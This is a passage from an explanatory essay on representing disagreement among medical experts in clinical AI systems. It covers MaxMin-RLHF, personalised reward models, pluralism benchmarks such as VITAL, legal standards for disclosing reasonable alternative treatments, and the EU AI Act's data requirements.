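*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes how the model learns to write answers, whereas a jury judges answers that already exist. The method starts with several reward models, one per group, and does not need to know which raters belong to which group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the main model in small steps, each towards the preferences of the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score.

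Suppose CBT therapists score a CBT reply 1 and a psychodynamic reply 0, while psychodynamic therapists do the opposite. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the method would train the model to give each reply half the time, whether the two groups made up 60% and 40% of the panel or 95% and 5%. If the model could write a reply that both groups scored 0.8, it would learn to prefer that reply, because the worst-served group's average score would then be 0.8 instead of 0.5.

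GPT-4 simulated all the raters in the test, so no experts or lay people took part. The table gives results for one of three pairs of simulated groups. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Training method | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
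| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin appears to have been tested with groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary training on equal groups. Across the three pairs, balancing the groups raised the average win rate by nearly 4 percentage points, and MaxMin added between 1 and 5 more. With only 50 test questions, the smaller gains could be due to chance. A developer could get much of the benefit by assigning seats evenly among the groups, without using a new algorithm.

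*MPO* (2025) objects that MaxMin training is unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation. The groups' scores are also hard to compare, because the usual preference formula depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model would change none of its predictions, but it would make that group look well served, so training would ignore it. The developer first has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which means deciding how much weight to give one school's dissatisfaction relative to another's.

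### Personal reward models

Barreto and colleagues go further and fit the reward to each person. Their model learns a set of features from everyone's choices and gives each person a weight for each feature. With two features, the score of a reply is:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

Here f₁ might measure how much a reply sets out practical exercises, and f₂ how much it explores feelings. A CBT therapist would probably have a large w₁, and a psychodynamic therapist a large w₂. For a newcomer, the software keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes a few comparisons. *LoRe* (2025) describes a similar method.

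The case for this is clear when opinion is almost evenly split. Barreto and colleagues note that if 51% of users prefer one answer, always giving it leaves 49% unhappy every time, while alternating between answers in proportion to their support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves a typical user who may not exist.

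The results with real people are less encouraging. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. On a large dataset of lay people's choices between chatbot answers, removing the personal part changed accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. They found no reliable benefit on a second dataset either. When they tried to adapt the model to new people using five comparisons from each, accuracy fell by about one point. They also report that a bug affected the published accuracy figures for LoRe.

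The method did work on artificial users to whom the researchers had given strongly different tastes. Each user's own weights predicted their choices 40 points better than another user's weights did. Lay people's preferences may therefore be too weak or too changeable to show up in this amount of data. Therapists from rival schools might differ more sharply and consistently, but there appears to be no published test on them.

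Even an accurate model of one user's preferences could make inherited bias worse. If the software learns that a doctor likes CBT, it will show her more CBT and fewer alternatives. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of filter bubbles and proposes limits on personalisation. For a clinical system, it makes more sense to fit reward models to the schools represented on an expert panel than to each user's preferences.

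### Cost, scarcity and tokenism

Expert time is the most obvious obstacle. Guan and colleagues modelled a doctor separately only if that doctor had graded at least 1,000 images. At two minutes per judgement, 1,000 judgements would take each expert more than 33 hours. Modelling three schools instead of 30 individuals helps, and so does saving the panel for disputed questions. Krause and colleagues trained their system on more than 1.6 million images with grades that took less expert time, and tuned it on 3,737 images that experts had fully discussed. A developer could similarly have two therapists from different schools screen the questions, then send the full panel only those on which the two disagreed.

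Some traditions have few experts available at any price. The jury software leaves a seat empty if too few raters match the seat's description, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the seats that moderators requested. That is better than inventing a juror from very little data. A developer who can find only one qualified physician of Tibetan medicine should say so and not present a simulation of that physician as the tradition's view.

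Tokenism is harder to prevent, because a developer can advertise that its panel includes a psychoanalyst even if the other members outvote her every time. Publishing votes by school would reveal this, but publishing the panel's membership, as Gordon and colleagues recommend for juries, would not. The developer could also retrain the model without the psychoanalyst's judgements and compare the answers on questions where she disagreed with the others. If those answers don't change, her judgements had no effect.

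### Telling an outlook from a mistake

Keeping minority votes separate can also preserve errors by treating them as differences in perspective. For example, if a doctor misremembers a maximum dose, a method that tries to improve results for the worst-served group might train the model to satisfy him.

The simplest check is to show experts some of the same cases again weeks later, without telling them. In Guan and colleagues' data, two doctors gave the same photograph different grades 44.6% of the time, and a doctor who saw a photograph twice gave it a different grade the second time in 29.3% of cases. This suggests that roughly two-thirds of the disagreement between doctors came from individual doctors' inconsistency, and a third from lasting differences between them.

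Delphi researchers use a similar idea. *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care* counts a result as stable only if at least 80% of the experts keep their answers from one round to the next. Checking individual answers matters because two experts could swap sides without changing the group average.

Consistency alone does not make a view defensible, however. Some of Krause and colleagues' retina specialists had been using a wider definition of which deposits near the centre of the retina required a referral. They might have applied it faithfully to every photograph, and a repeat test would then have classed it as a stable outlook. In fact it departed from the study's protocol, and the specialists corrected it once they compared notes. A developer therefore needs several kinds of evidence about a dissenting judgement:

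| What the developer finds | Likely explanation | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The expert changes the answer when the case returns | Carelessness or a borderline case | Collect more judgements and average them |
| The expert repeats it, but others from the same school disagree | Personal habit | Ask for reasons, and do not credit it to the school |
| The school shares it, but it contradicts a checkable fact | Shared error | Correct it |
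| The school shares it and can support it with reasons or evidence | Defensible alternative | Keep it as a separate judgement |

Someone still has to decide whether the reasons are good enough, and a referee from the majority school may set too high a standard. RAND gives every panel member the same review of the research before they rate anything. This helps because dissenters and referees then argue from the same studies.

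## Showing users more than one approach, and where to stop

A developer who has kept each school's judgements separate still has to decide what users see. Language models often discuss several views and then recommend only one. When Chandak and colleagues gave models medical dilemmas, the models mentioned an average of 86% of the values at stake, with both sides counted equally, but usually stuck to one recommendation.

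### Three ways to represent disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of pluralism, or ways for an AI system to reflect more than one view. A system with Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of political ideas that the public finds acceptable, presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A system with steerable pluralism adopts whichever view the user selects. A system with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people would.

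For the patient with moderate depression, an Overton-pluralistic system would describe CBT, antidepressants, psychodynamic therapy and combined treatment. A steerable system would answer as a psychodynamic therapist if the patient asked it to. If a panel of psychiatrists split 60/40 between CBT and psychodynamic therapy, a distributional system would recommend CBT to 60% of these patients and psychodynamic therapy to the other 40%.

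Success at one of these doesn't show success at the others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a system can respond to a request for a particular perspective without representing it faithfully. A string of questions about the patient's childhood would differ from the default answer, but a psychodynamic therapist might not recognise it as her approach.

### Why a patient should not receive a treatment by lot

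Matching the spread of opinion is the right aim for a survey. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using distributional models to simulate populations and test questionnaires. If 600 of 1,000 psychiatrists would answer a question with CBT, a researcher gets a much more accurate picture of their views from a model that gives that answer 600 times in 1,000 than from one that gives it every time.

A patient usually asks once and sees one answer. Under a distributional system, two patients with identical notes could get different advice for reasons unrelated to either of them, and neither would learn that there had been a choice. The percentages also reflect the psychiatrists' views rather than the patient's circumstances. Someone who had already finished two courses of CBT would still have a 60% chance of being advised to try it, unless the developer had polled the panel about patients like him.

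The best argument for a lottery is that it keeps both traditions in use and, if the therapies work equally well, leaves patients no worse off on average. Clinical trials also assign treatments at random, but their participants know this and have agreed to it, and the trials produce knowledge that helps later patients. Two therapies with the same average results are also not equal for a patient who dreads homework, or for one who doesn't want to discuss his family. The 60/40 split is still worth reporting, because a patient learns more from hearing that psychiatrists disagree than from being given one of their opinions at random.

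### Tests of pluralism in health

The main health benchmark is VITAL, which Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built from existing surveys, opinion polls and collections of moral dilemmas. It contains 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. For the Overton test, a model comments on one of 1,649 situations, each with a list of relevant values, about seven on average. An answer about "Abstain from vaccination", for example, should cover health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A program checks the answer sentence by sentence and reports the share of the listed values that the answer expresses.

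Shetty and colleagues compared models' ordinary answers with those they gave when prompted for pluralism. They also tested Modular Pluralism, in which several small models, each trained on a different community's texts, write comments for a main model to summarise. All the models were general-purpose. The pluralism prompt beat Modular Pluralism on all eight preference-trained models.

Two later methods do better than Modular Pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents EthosAgents, which creates six characters for each situation, such as a "Public Health Steward", and summarises their comments. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects six of 31 values and shifts a model's internal activity towards each in turn while the model writes a comment. Both papers leave the plain prompt out of their main comparisons.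 The table adds it by combining published scores for the seven models that all three teams tested.

| Method | Average share of values covered | Models on which it beat the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 26.9% | 1 of 7 |
| Plain prompt asking for pluralism | 31.4% | – |
| Modular Pluralism | 20.3% | 0 of 7 |
| EthosAgents | 29.9% | 3 of 7 |
| VISPA | 36.4% | 7 of 7 |

VISPA beats the prompt by 2 to 13 percentage points on this measure. The measure is flawed, though, because a longer answer has more chances to mention a value, as Shetty and colleagues acknowledge. ChatGPT averaged 5.2 sentences and 18.1% coverage with Modular Pluralism, and 11.6 sentences and 32.2% with the plain prompt.

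Choosing relevant values also seems to affect the benchmark score less than it should. On the six models for which Zheng and colleagues report the comparison, VISPA covered 36.7% of the listed values when it selected relevant ones to write about, and 34.7% when it picked six at random. A benchmark on which random values do nearly as well is a poor guide to whether an answer contains the right alternatives. Two volunteers preferred VISPA's answers to the unaided models' in 84% of comparisons, but they judged which answer better reflected pluralistic values, not which would be more useful to a patient.

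VITAL mostly tests moral and political views about health, so an answer could cover every listed value and still name only one therapy. Most of the models are also small and well out of date. Specialist training evidently didn't give one of them, Llama 2, much more breadth. When Shetty and colleagues replaced it with a version specialised in mental health, coverage rose only from 20.6% to 23.5% without added instructions, and it fell from 15.2% to 12.0% with Modular Pluralism.

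A developer can reasonably start with a plain instruction, which costs almost nothing, but the instruction has to specify which alternatives to include.

### Which alternatives deserve room

Courts had to decide when to respect a minority approach long before AI. In British negligence law, a doctor meets the Bolam test, from a 1957 English case, by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable*). The doctor doesn't have to be in the majority. In a later case, Bolitho, the court added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis, so doctors can't make a practice acceptable merely by following it.

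American courts have a similar "respectable minority" rule. According to a legal guide from Louisiana State University, jurors may even decide that the minority's standard is the proper one and that a doctor who followed the majority was negligent. States differ on how much support a minority needs. *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a 1993 law journal article, describes a Pennsylvania patient who suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet while repairing his broken leg. The trial judge had told the jury that support from a "reputable and respected body" of experts was enough. The state's supreme court required a "considerable number", but left juries to decide how many that was.

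Pennsylvania judges have identified two other useful limits on the rule. One court refused to apply it to a missed case of pneumonia, because the experts disagreed about the diagnosis, not the treatment. An opinion in *Gala v. Hamilton* says that one person's teachings do not make a school if nobody else has adopted them.

These rules protect a doctor who has chosen a defensible treatment, but they don't settle what she must tell the patient. The UK Supreme Court addressed that in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention this because she believed that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby was seriously injured.

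The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The judges refused to leave that question to medical opinion, because a patient may have good reasons that are not medical.

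In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court decided who determines which alternatives are reasonable. A man died after his cardiologist decided against anti-inflammatory drugs for his chest complaint. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but a responsible body of opinion supported her decision, so she was not negligent in not discussing them with him. The court gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If a responsible body of opinion supports a doctor in ruling out six, she must still describe the other four, with their advantages and disadvantages. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that she can't tell the patient only about the options she prefers.

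This rule lets a doctor omit a treatment that one responsible school supports, provided that another responsible school rejects it. That is tolerable with human doctors because the patient can get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere. But a developer who copied the rule exactly could leave an entire tradition out of a chatbot's answers to every user. Developers should therefore reverse the rule and consider any alternative that one responsible school supports, even if another would not offer it.

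Doctors may object to a system suggesting treatments they consider inappropriate, and the court gave this concern as one reason for its rule. A system can address it by naming an alternative without recommending it, and by saying who supports it and why others do not. It can also leave out alternatives whose differences would not matter to a reasonable patient.

A widely supported approach can still be wrong, so a developer needs to look at the evidence as well as the number of supporters. GRADE, the framework for rating medical evidence mentioned earlier, has separate ratings for the certainty of the evidence, from high to very low, and for how strongly a guideline panel recommends a treatment. A weak recommendation means that well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently, so an answer most needs to name an alternative in these cases.

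### Three cases

Psychodynamic therapy for moderate depression passes these tests. NICE accepts it as a first treatment, its results in trials are close to those of CBT, and many patients would care about the difference between practising skills and exploring relationships. The answer does not have to list it first. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, psychodynamic therapy should not be presented as an equal option, because exposure-based CBT has much stronger support. No school of therapy belongs in every answer, so developers have to judge each treatment for the particular condition.

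A minority reading of a statute needs different evidence, because an interpretation can't be tested by experiment. A lawyer would look for lower-court rulings, dissenting judgments and serious commentary, and would check whether a higher court has already settled the question. If a police force asks about the EU AI Act's disputed rule on sorting people by race, for example, the system should give both readings and say that following the stricter one avoids the risk of breaking the law. If the EU's top court had rejected one reading, the system should state the settled rule, but it could still explain the rejected reading to a lawyer who wanted to challenge the ruling.

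A system should not offer conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation, as an option. Research gives no sound reason to think it works and has linked it to serious harm, and major medical and psychological associations reject it. It has sincere practitioners, but having supporters is not enough to justify including it. Leaving it out when a user hasn't asked about it is not inherited bias. If a user does ask, the system should describe it accurately and explain why it does not offer it.

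### The case for a single answer

Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can produce false balance, in which weak and strong positions appear equally credible. For example, an answer would mislead readers if it gave one paragraph to the evidence that vaccines do not cause autism and another to the claim that they do, even if every sentence were accurate. Their definition allows this because it counts an answer as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. On a professional question, the relevant population is competent practitioners, not the public.

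They suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this. A developer who has a panel's votes and a guideline's ratings could supply those figures instead of asking the model to estimate them.

Another drawback of showing several approaches is that answers get longer. A hurried doctor may stop reading before the alternatives, and a distressed patient may not be able to weigh ten treatments. In *Montgomery*, the court said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". It also considered the objections that consultations are too short for such discussions and that some patients would rather trust their doctor. It replied that patients can decline the information, and that the law should make even hurried doctors pause to discuss it with those who want it.

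Some users need only one instruction. Someone whose face has suddenly drooped on one side should be told to call an ambulance, without a comparison of different schools of neurology. The *Montgomery* duty also does not apply to urgent treatment of patients who cannot decide for themselves. A nurse who asks for her hospital's dosing protocol should get only that protocol.

For most other questions, a system can recommend one approach and name the main alternative. The patient with depression might read: "CBT is a good first choice. Short-term psychodynamic therapy is an accepted alternative, and it may suit you better if difficulties in close relationships are part of the problem." These two sentences tell him when he might prefer the alternative, which a bare list would not. The court expected something similar of Mrs Montgomery's doctor, who was free to explain why she preferred one option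 once her patient understood the case for each.

This format still favours the tradition described in the first sentence, so the developer needs to justify the order with a reason that applies where the patient lives.

### Asking before answering

Sometimes a short question is better than a list of alternatives. The chatbots that assumed American law in Wang and Suresh's audit could have asked which country the user lived in. Questions take time too, so a system should ask only when the reply could change its advice.

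Asking about preferences helps only if the system acts on the answer. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" to two patient cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Four general-purpose models answered each case 13 times, once with each of 12 preferences and once with none, for a total of 104 trials. The models also rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5.

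The models acknowledged the patient's preference every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but the study defines that maximum as four points, which makes it 13% to 27%. When the preference implied more or less aggressive treatment, the ratings moved in the expected direction 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

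A small shift is not always a fault, because some preferences should not change the treatment, and two of the models started at an average of 2, which left them little room to become more cautious. The study was a small pilot in which the models rated their own advice. Still, it gives a reason to distrust an answer that merely repeats what the patient said. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift, while making it score each treatment against those values increased it, though neither change was statistically significant.

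Chandak and colleagues found a similar limit when they rewrote sentences in their dilemmas to express the opposite values. Three models changed their choices in 23% of cases, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original case. Even with the values reversed, the models usually kept their original recommendation. Before relying on a question about preferences, a developer should run the same case with opposite replies and check whether the advice changes when it should.

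### What makers should disclose

Users can allow for a bias they know about. A developer should name the main guidelines and collections behind a system, with their countries, languages and dates. It should say how many experts supplied examples or ratings, where they practise and which schools trained them. It should report how often the experts disagreed on each kind of question and how it combined their judgements. For depression, a useful statement might read: "This system suggests CBT first. Sixty of our 100 psychiatrists preferred it, and 70 of the 100 trained mainly in CBT."

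OpenAI and OpenEvidence have published much less than this about their medical products. DynaMed does better by publishing lists of its sources, but the lists include no information about experts.

Some researchers want a standard label for the values in healthcare AI tools. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, to show whether a tool tends to favour saving money, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, the label would add to ordinary model documentation by showing how closely a system's choices match those of groups such as patients and insurers.

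One label per model would probably be too coarse. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the cardiology case and 3 in the cancer case. A psychotherapy label would need separate entries for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. It would also need to name professional traditions, because two therapists can give equal weight to a patient's wishes and still offer different therapies.

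### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some disclosure compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 10, makers must track where their training and testing data came from and how people labelled it, and must look for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must also suit the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system.

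These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

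The later date will therefore apply to many clinical tools. It will apply to a therapy chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, which depends partly on its maker's stated purpose. Software that helps judges research and interpret the law is on the stand-alone list, but a chatbot that answers a worker's question about overtime generally is not.

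Article 10 covers one part of inherited bias well. A maker that sold a French hospital a system trained mainly on American guidelines would have to consider whether the data suited France. The rule on biases is less helpful because it mainly concerns harm and discrimination, so a system that suggested CBT first to every patient, whatever their sex or ethnicity, could probably satisfy it. The Omnibus also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This should make it easier to find unequal treatment of patient groups, but patients' data will not show which school trained the experts.

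Much of the required documentation will go to regulators and assessors, not the public. Hospitals will receive instructions for use, which must include relevant information about the training data where appropriate. A patient who wants to know why a chatbot keeps suggesting CBT will still depend largely on what its maker chooses to publish.
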